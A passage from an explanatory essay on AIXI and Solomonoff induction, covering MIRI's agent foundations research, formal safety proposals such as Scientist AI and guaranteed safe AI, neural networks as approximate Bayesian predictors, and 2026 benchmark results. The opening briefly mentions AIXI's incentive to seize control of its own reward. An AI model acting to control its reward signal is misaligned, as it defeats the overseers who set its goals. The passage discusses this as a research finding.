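A complete specification gives critics a definite agent to examine. When someone proves that AIXI would do something harmful, its defenders can't reply that they meant a different agent. Researchers can also study an agent's faults long before anyone can build it, as they did with AIXI's incentive to control its own reward.

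But designers who know exactly how an agent learns may still not know what it has learned. The programs that best explain AIXI's experience could be enormous and impossible for people to read. A bounded version might be as hard to inspect as a trained neural network. Cyc's rules were readable only because people had written them.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein call the relevant research "highly reliable agent designs". It covers how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, deal with mathematical statements it hasn't proved, and reason about agents smarter than itself.

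Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts about this research in 2017. He agreed that AIXI was an unsatisfactory account of how an AI should reason, and that building very powerful systems without understanding them would be dangerous. But he saw only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build AI that does what they want, even if they had little other safety research to rely on. He lowered this estimate to 10% after considering the alternatives.

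Dewey had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal agent had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he considered AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor particularly strong examples of this. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was useful for inspiration, but he thought this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also expected a promising theory to have more supporters among AI researchers. He preferred the approach of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still thought the research deserved some funding, because a 10% chance that it would help was worth having and few others would pay for it.

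Soares conceded part of this in his reply to Dewey. He said AIXI has had limited influence partly because it combines ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and tree search, and the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts. He compared the mistakes he worried about to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this has caused security flaws ever since. The example shows how much harm a small early choice can do, but programmers learned about this one mainly from experience, which is how Dewey expected them to discover many of the problems with AI.

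Others deny that MIRI ever had a definite plan to build such an agent. One defender says this was a distant goal, as building rockets might be for someone taking high-school physics, and that the immediate aim was to reduce confusion by finding out what researchers didn't understand. The same defender says the researchers largely gave up because the work was slow and they didn't expect to finish it before systems based on language models became powerful. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research. The defender's account is a fair defence of the research as basic science, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that the research would have produced the first general AI.

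### The comparison with thermodynamics

The most modest claim for AIXI, that it can guide people who build something else, is also the easiest to defend. Genewein and colleagues' comparison with thermodynamics is useful because the history of engines shows what such a theory can do and when people tend to develop one.

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of the ideal engine in 1824, more than a century later. His theory implies that no engine running between a hot temperature $T_h$ and a cold one $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, can turn more than a fraction

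$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of its heat into work. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is one third. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up the ideal cycle, but he kept the very high compression it had led him to, and his engine was far more efficient than the steam engines of the time. Carnot's theory therefore changed what somebody built, though it came much too late for the first engine.

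AIXI is harder to use in this way because nobody can calculate how well it would translate a contract or plan an experiment, whereas an engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures. Genewein and colleagues mainly use the theory to reason about the limits of intelligence, such as how little data any system could learn from. They write that scalable practical algorithms remain "elusive", and that engineers may build even a superintelligence before anyone has fully connected the theory with practice.

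The theory has had some influence. According to Soares's essay for MIRI, DeepMind's founders named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start working on general AI. But the company then relied mainly on neural networks, and its own researchers admit that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. This suggests that AIXI has so far done more to encourage engineers to work on general AI than to guide how they build it.

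### Formal programmes that aim at working systems

Some current research programmes try to keep the benefits of a mathematical specification without having to compute AIXI. They differ mainly in how much they rely on neural networks.

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the observations, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. This is close to Solomonoff's method, and it shares that method's preference for simple theories. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

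One intended use of a formal design is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, while a second has a probability of 1% and gives it a 50% chance. The average risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 0.6%. If the limit is 0.5%, the checker blocks the action, though it would have allowed it if it had used only the more likely theory.

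Scientist AI would leave nearly all the computation to neural networks, which would propose the theories and estimate the probabilities. The mathematics defines the answers that training should approach. A network only approximates those answers, though, and its errors may be largest in unfamiliar situations, where a safety check matters most. If Scientist AI worked, it could perform many of the tasks expected of a general AI. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, so its safety would depend partly on how people used it.

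In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio, Russell and others set out a broader framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system will have only those effects. For an automatic insulin pump, the model would describe how food and insulin affect a patient's blood sugar, and the statement might require that the chance of a dangerously low level stay below one in a million. The same year, the British research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, based on this approach.

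Neural networks could design the pump's controller, help write the model and search for the proof. People would review the model and the safety requirement, and a conventional program would check the proof, as Lean does in mathematics, so nobody would need to trust the networks. But the proof applies to the patient only if the model is accurate, and an error about how exercise affects blood sugar could make a valid proof useless. The framework suits jobs with well-understood risks much better than it suits a general assistant, because nobody knows how to write down which of an assistant's effects are acceptable. It also relies on capable AI to do much of the modelling and proving, so it is mainly a way to use advanced AI safely, not to create it.

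Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 learning-theoretic agenda stays closest to Hutter's original ambition. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that includes limits on computing time and guarantees how quickly an agent will learn. One result is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel from 2020. For every realistic version of AIXI, the world is too complex to match any of the agent's hypotheses exactly, and infra-Bayesianism deals with this problem.

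An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose action A always earns 0.4, and B earns between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on something the agent can't model. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign a probability to every possible value. Kosoy's agent assumes the worst value in the range and chooses A. If it learns that B never earns less than 0.5, it switches to B. Such a bound can hold in a world far more complex than the agent, even one that contains the agent. But assuming the worst can make the agent too cautious. If B actually earns 0.9, the agent loses more than half the available reward unless another of its hypotheses gives it a reason to try B.

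Kosoy plans to develop the theory behind this agenda until somebody can translate it into a program, without reserving any part of the agent for neural networks. A neural network could supply the learning if someone proved that it met the required guarantees, but nobody has proved anything that strong about large networks on realistic tasks. If the plan succeeded, it would therefore be a route to general AI in the full sense, but the theory would have to produce a competitive learning method before the companies that already have one built general AI without it.

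## Are large neural networks already approximations of AIXI?

Kosoy's agents would have to compete with the large neural networks that companies already sell. Hutter and some of his colleagues at DeepMind suggest that these networks may themselves approximate part of his theory, even though few of their builders had it in mind. If so, AIXI describes the leading approach to general AI instead of competing with it. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, give the fullest version of the argument, and DeepMind's report on superintelligence relies on it. It has four steps:

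1. Training a network to predict data is the same as training it to compress data.
2. A network trained on many tasks learns to predict as a Bayesian would who knew how common each task was.
3. With enough variety in the tasks, its predictions approach those of Solomonoff's predictor.
4. Planning can come from further training, or from a search built around the network.

### Predicting and compressing

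A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its log-loss, which for a text $x_1 \ldots x_n$ is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \rho(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

where $\rho$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To within two bits, this is also the size of the file that a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. A token costs 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 therefore needs 3 million bits for a million tokens, and one that always gives it 1/4 needs 2 million.

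Arithmetic coding achieves this. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the word "AIXI". The example model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the numbers from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so the coder keeps 60% of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more letters, the range is much narrower, and the coder writes down a binary fraction that identifies it, 0101010. That takes 7 bits, compared with 32 in an ordinary text file. Anyone with the same model can use the number to retrace the ranges and recover the word.

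Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor in this sense. If another predictor can be written as a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor compresses any text to at most 1,000 bits more than that predictor would, whether the text is a page or a whole library.

The first step of the argument is therefore a theorem. But it applies to every predictor that gives probabilities, including very crude ones, so it isn't enough to show that a network resembles Solomonoff's predictor.

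Delétang and colleagues measured how general the compression is. They cut a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, for any data | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG, for images | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
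| FLAC, for audio | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, but it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (These results are from the 2026 review. The original paper's abstract reports even smaller compressed sizes for Chinchilla, 43.4% of the raw size for images and 16.4% for speech.) The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. Chinchilla must have learned something that carries over to other kinds of data, but the comparison doesn't show whether that came from its size or from its much larger and more varied training text.

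Chinchilla looks worse in the last column because its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of data being compressed. The universal prior penalises long programs, so a fair comparison with Solomonoff's predictor has to count the parameters somehow. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that networks with up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors even when the networks' size is counted, but only on kinds of data they were trained on.

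Compressed size can also be measured by counting the length of the training program instead of the parameters. This program is usually short, and anyone can run it to rebuild the network. The network then starts out untrained, so its bad early predictions add to the compressed size. Large networks do better by this measure, which is also closer to Solomonoff's, but Delétang and colleagues didn't use it because compressing and decompressing would each require training the network again.

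### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, which pays anyone who can compress a sample of Wikipedia into a smaller file than the record holder. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes the contest's premise as the idea that the ability to compress information is equivalent to intelligence. The sample has been one gigabyte since 2020. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, and everything must run within about two days on one processor core without a graphics chip.

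The contest has been a poor measure of progress in AI. The record fell from about 117 megabytes when the one-gigabyte version began to about 111 in 2024, an improvement of 5%. Over roughly the same years, language models went from GPT-2, which could hardly keep a story consistent for a page, to GPT-4, which passed law exams. The prizewinners also moved toward neural networks. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top entry is a variant of the program CMIX, which uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict one bit at a time. But the rules exclude the huge networks and computing budgets behind most of the progress. Chinchilla's 8.3% would easily beat the record if the model's 140 gigabytes didn't count, though it may have had an unfair advantage, since its training text probably included many of the same articles.

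There is better evidence for the idea behind the prize. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares how well language models compress text from outside sources, and reports that their benchmark scores rise almost linearly with compression. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also treats compression as a useful sign of performance on other tasks. But this is a correlation among systems of the same general type; CMIX compresses Wikipedia far better than gzip, yet can't answer a question about the text.

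### Learning to predict like a Bayesian

The second step explains how a network could behave like a Bayesian without being programmed with Bayes' rule. Suppose a network trains on thousands of short records of coin tosses. Half come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time. The records don't show which coin produced them.

Of every 1,000 records, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next toss is heads in 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, or 340 of the 500. To minimise its log-loss, the network must predict heads with a probability of 68% after seeing one head. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two coins gets the same answer, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. The same reasoning applies to longer records and to any mixture of tasks. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its predictions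 adapt to its input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

This result assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Researchers can check both on problems where the exact Bayesian answer is known. In work that Genewein and colleagues review, networks matched the Bayesian answer for coins with an unknown bias and nearly matched it for coins whose bias changes at unknown moments. For the changing coins, total log-loss over 256 tosses differed by around a hundredth of a bit.

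In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used a harder test, directly connected with AIXI. They trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which the exact prediction method is context-tree weighting. Veness and colleagues had programmed this method into MC-AIXI-CTW as its learning half. The best networks were the largest Transformers (the type behind today's language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type with a running memory), which learned from examples to make predictions almost indistinguishable from the exact method's.

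However, the networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on sequences of 1,024, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly. Context-tree weighting works equally well at any length. The Transformers had learned to imitate the Bayesian method on data like their training data, but had not learned the method.

There is also evidence against the second step for real language models. Suppose a model is reading a list of independent coin tosses and predicts heads with a probability of 70%. If it generates the next toss itself and then predicts again, the new probability may be higher or lower, but if the model is Bayesian it will still average 70%, because a toss the model generated contains no new information about the coin. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate a condition of this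 kind. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory implies Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is correct, but it makes the theory hard to refute with any real model, unless somebody can also calculate how far from perfect the model should be.

### Training on random programs

A Bayesian predictor matches Solomonoff's only if its training tasks include every computable pattern, weighted by simplicity. Nobody can compute those weights, but it is easy to sample from them by running random bits as a program on a universal computer and recording the output. Short programs come up more often, in exactly the proportions of the universal prior.

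Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with BrainPhoque, a programming language with seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output, because some programs never finish. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers also made useful combinations of instructions more likely, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that this kind of change keeps the result universal as long as every program still has some chance of appearing.

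Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes on sequences produced by programs. Larger networks predicted better. All the networks had a lower log-loss than a benchmark based on the lengths of those programs, which they had never seen. But the researchers describe this benchmark as rather loose, so beating it doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff's predictor, whose loss nobody can calculate.

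More encouragingly, the Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string of symbols. But the authors say they can't guarantee that their networks mimic Solomonoff's universality. The experiment shows that the training method works on short sequences from small programs, but not how much larger the networks and programs would have to be to produce anything like general AI.

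### From random programs to human text

Language models train on internet text rather than random programs. Genewein and colleagues argue in their review that this is a reasonable substitute, because the text comes from many different processes, including people calculating, arguing, telling stories and writing software. A network has to learn something about these processes to predict the text they produce. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human text even has an advantage over most random programs, because it concerns tasks that people care about.

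But the proof of universality doesn't cover this substitute. The proof assumes that every program has some chance of appearing in the training data, and human text leaves out nearly all programs. The review calls the internet "highly biased but approximately universal", and nobody has measured how good that approximation is.

Even with ideal data, a small training error could lead to much larger prediction errors in some environments. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor whose log-loss is on average $\eta$ (eta) bits higher than that of the exact Bayesian mixture. The weighted average of its extra prediction error over all environments is at most roughly $\eta$, but in a single environment with weight $w$ the extra error can be as large as about $\eta/w$.

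Suppose $\eta$ is a thousandth of a bit and the beginning of some sequence has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. A predictor could guess at random for the 1,000 symbols after that beginning and raise its average loss by no more than $\eta$, because that beginning is so rare. In an environment that always produces this sequence, it would make all 1,000 random guesses. Solomonoff's exact predictor makes at most 27 mistakes on a sequence from a 20-bit program, which also has a weight of about one in a million.

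Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can have excellent average scores and still fail on rare tasks. Their result also suggests adding training examples of rare but important tasks. If no task is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the extra error is at most proportional to $\log C + C\eta$, and the added examples lower this limit by reducing $C$.

According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg found that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's method can have any of the method's optimality properties. As with any computable predictor, someone can write a program whose output defeats a given network, but such sequences hardly ever occur in practice. A network can therefore be very useful even though none of the theorems apply to it, but the evidence for its usefulness has to come from experiments, not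 from its resemblance to Solomonoff's method.

### Adding planning

So far the argument covers only prediction, which is half of AIXI. For planning, the other half, supporters of the argument point to Self-AIXI and AIQI, which in theory leave most of the planning to a good enough predictor.

In a practical example from chess, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained Transformers on 10 million games in which Stockfish, a very strong chess program that searches through possible moves, had evaluated each position. The networks learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations and played the move with the best prediction. The table gives some of the results, though the systems differ in their training and in what information they receive about the game.

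| Player | Search before each move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish | 50 milliseconds | 2711 | 99.8% |

Most of the test positions were new to the Transformer, so it can't have memorised the answers to them. Its predictions captured a good deal of Stockfish's planning, but Stockfish first had to do that planning for 530 million positions. Search also still helps, as AlphaZero's improvement shows. The Transformer's rating was 412 points below Stockfish's, so on average it would score only about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

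A network trained on other people's actions can also make errors when it starts to act, because it may treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose half of all patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection. Doctors order a test and give antibiotics to 90% of those who have the infection and 10% of those who don't. A network trained on the prescriptions alone, without the test results, correctly learns that a patient on antibiotics has a 90% chance of being infected. If the network then prescribes antibiotics itself without a test, and treats that prescription like the ones in its training data, it will predict a 90% chance of infection, although the chance is still 50%.

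Researchers call this mistake a causal delusion. AIXI doesn't make it, because its environment programs take the agent's actions as inputs, and only the percepts that follow change the programs' weights. Pedro Ortega has proposed a version of Solomonoff's method that treats an agent's own actions the same way, but nobody has tested it in practice. Training a network by letting it act and rewarding good results should reduce the problem, because the training data then includes the effects of the network's own actions. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent this way on a vast range of simulated tasks, and it can learn a new one in a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people do.

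Language models have also had trouble using what they know. In a 2024 test called LMAct, leading models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but often played it badly, and showing them more expert games frequently didn't help. Newer models are much more capable, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to the size of this gap now. In early 2026, though, Genewein and colleagues still described performance on interactive tasks as brittle.

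In their report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of today's models. Continual learning is the most important difference from AIXI, which updates its beliefs after every percept. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it forgets what it learned in a conversation unless that information is stored. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the theory gives "some non-trivial arguments" for taking current methods much further, but that these are "neither complete nor conclusive at the moment". They also leave open how closely the planning software that companies build around their models resembles AIXI's planning.

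### When would the label explain something?

Even if each step held up, calling a network an approximation of AIXI might explain very little. Any forecaster who improves gets closer to Solomonoff's predictions, because both approach the truth. By that standard, a good weather service also approximates Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly objects that a low prediction loss doesn't show that a model is biased toward short programs. A model could do equally well on ordinary text by learning which patterns are common.

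The two explanations predict different results on a sequence that is simple but unfamiliar, such as the digits of the square root of 7,919. A short program prints them all, so Solomonoff's predictor would make a limited number of mistakes and then get every digit right. A Transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, which isn't enough to calculate the ten-thousandth digit in one step, so it would have to guess. It can get around this by writing out intermediate steps or by running a program. The objection is therefore much stronger against the network alone than against a system that can use a computer, though next-token prediction doesn't describe what such a system does very well.

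Some evidence suggests that neural networks prefer simplicity. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite work showing that networks with random parameters, before any training, already tend to compute simple functions. They also found that their networks did worse on sequences from longer programs, but longer programs probably produce sequences that are harder for almost any predictor.

A more convincing test would use sequences generated by programs that are absent from the training data and written in a language chosen beforehand. On a sequence from a 200-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor has a total log-loss of at most 200 bits, however long the sequence is. Researchers could check whether a network's total loss also levels off, and whether its final value rises by roughly one bit for each bit added to the program's length. If the network had learned only common patterns, its total loss would keep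 growing slightly with every symbol.

They could also use beginnings that fit two different programs. If one program is three bits shorter, the universal prior favours its continuation by 8 to 1. The important cases are those where the longer program's continuation looks more like ordinary text. If, across many such pairs, the network's odds followed program length rather than familiarity, that would be good evidence that the theory describes what the network does. A few pairs wouldn't be enough, because program lengths depend on the choice of programming language.

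AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair test must also compare it with a network plus its training procedure, as the DeepMind report points out. A model trained on much of the internet should be compared with an AIXI that has been given the same data. The report adds that a large Transformer may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to do better only once the tasks are broad enough.

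### Did the theory lead to these systems?

Whether or not AIXI describes large networks, it did little to help anyone build them. The theorists were mainly explaining a success that engineers had already achieved. Google researchers designed the Transformer in 2017 to translate languages, and OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018. Ortega and colleagues published the connection between this kind of training and Bayesian prediction in 2019, and the experiments with compression and random programs came in 2023 and 2024.

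There was some influence. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, said in a 2023 lecture that he had thought of learning from unlabelled data as compression since 2016, with Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal. That idea is part of AIXI's foundations, but it is decades older than AIXI and doesn't involve an agent. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* is a clearer case on a much smaller scale. It credits the Hutter Prize as the original inspiration for its neural network, which tackles a set of visual puzzles by compressing them, without first training on other data.

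The theory could still have a larger influence. Grau-Moya and colleagues want to mix the output of random programs into the ordinary training data of future models, and Li and Teng's result is a reason to expect this to help with tasks that human text seldom covers. If a company tried this and its models became more general as a result, the theory would have changed what the company built.

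## Which approach is closest to general AI, and what did experts expect?

Large neural networks are so capable that people argue over whether one of them is already a general AI, so if AIXI's theory is to shape the first one, companies will have to apply it soon. In 2012, when two philosophers at Oxford began polling experts on the best approach to general AI, it was far from obvious that neural networks would lead.

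### The survey of 2012 and 2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report on a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in four groups. They asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to the median-human definition of general AI.

| Group | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
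| Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% |

The first question was which research approaches might contribute the most to such a machine. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, including these:

| Approach | Share of respondents |
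|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods copied from the brain's own computations | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

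AIXI rests on algorithmic complexity theory, the study of program length, but the survey did not list AIXI itself as an option. The numbers of respondents who ticked this theory and logic-based systems differed by about one. The average respondent ticked nearly five options, so ticking an approach was hardly a prediction that it would beat the others.

Müller and Bostrom warn that "the particular options are not of much significance". They compiled the list from many sources, partly to get people thinking about what such a machine would involve before asking them when it would arrive. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 30 respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 10%.

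The sample has problems, because two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and anyone who belonged to two groups was counted in both. This probably matters less for the question about approaches, where the groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. Of the participants in the conferences on general AI, 46% chose it, while none of the most cited authors did.

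In hindsight, the respondents did fairly well. Today's systems combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and each got more than a third of the votes. The survey began weeks after AlexNet, a neural network, won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin and started the present boom. But the answers don't show how many people expected these three things to succeed together. A fifth of respondents thought AIXI's mathematical foundation might help, and its more cautious defenders claim about as much now.

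### How the leading systems work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pretraining, a network learns to predict a vast amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Alignment work tries to make the model do what people intend. Engineers then connect the model to a harness, software that gives it tools and manages what it remembers.

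Anthropic and Google follow the same broad approach. The lead often changes hands among these companies without a change in method. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

None of these systems was developed from AIXI or logic-based AI. The Transformer came from work on translation, and Ronald Williams published the basic method for training a network on rewarded attempts in 1992, eight years before Hutter's first paper on AIXI. Hutter and his colleagues argue that such networks approximate part of his theory, but that doesn't mean the networks were derived from it.

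### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, resembles AIXI's setting more than most tests do. A system plays a simple game it has never seen, without being told the rules or the goal. On each turn, it receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and chooses an action. To get full marks, it must finish every level in about as few actions as people who are new to the game.

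That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The table adds the December scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
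|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. This isn't obviously unfair, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but only the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface.

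With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

Astra's way of playing has something in common with both AIXI and logic-based AI. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw.

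In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned this behaviour into a fixed procedure called Schema. A language model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests it against the record of past turns, revises it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games by itself and 95% with Schema. Nobody has independently verified the higher score, and it is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed the low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

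Like Schema, AIXI treats hypotheses as programs, drops the ones that contradict its history and plans with the rest. But AIXI considers every program, while Schema's language model writes a few that seem plausible given its training. People had to write the rules for McCarthy's advice taker, whereas a neural network writes them for Schema. Zeng and colleagues took the name Schema from the philosopher Immanuel Kant and compare their method to the way physicists work. It probably resembles AIXI because different people found the same sensible way to learn an unknown world.

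### Longer tasks and real work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives the same tasks to people and models, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released since 2024 have improved faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in a year.

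The measurement becomes unreliable when models succeed at most of the longest tasks, because the data then contain no task length at which they fail half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still finds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

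A horizon is also easy to misread. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of its 16-hour tasks, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. Progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

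Results from office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. That figure is OpenAI's own, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

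However, Epoch's employees and METR's researchers are specialists. Most people couldn't design a useful test of AI either, so a model that fails to may still be above the human median. These results are strong evidence that AI can't replace experts, but only weak evidence that it hasn't reached the level of a typical person.

### Has general AI arrived?

When GPT-6 Astra came out, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, but Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, says OpenAI never made the claim.

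Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. In November he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. ARC Prize requires a system to be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a single lasting weakness would disqualify it. The median-human definition requires only that a system match a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Today's models may well meet it for short tasks that need only text, images and code. They are less convincing on work that lasts for weeks, where a person learns on the job and notices when something has gone wrong. Nobody has tested a model against ordinary people on a representative sample of such work, so confident claims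 on either side go beyond the evidence. But no other kind of system is close enough to general AI for people to disagree about whether it qualifies.

### Doubts about scaling

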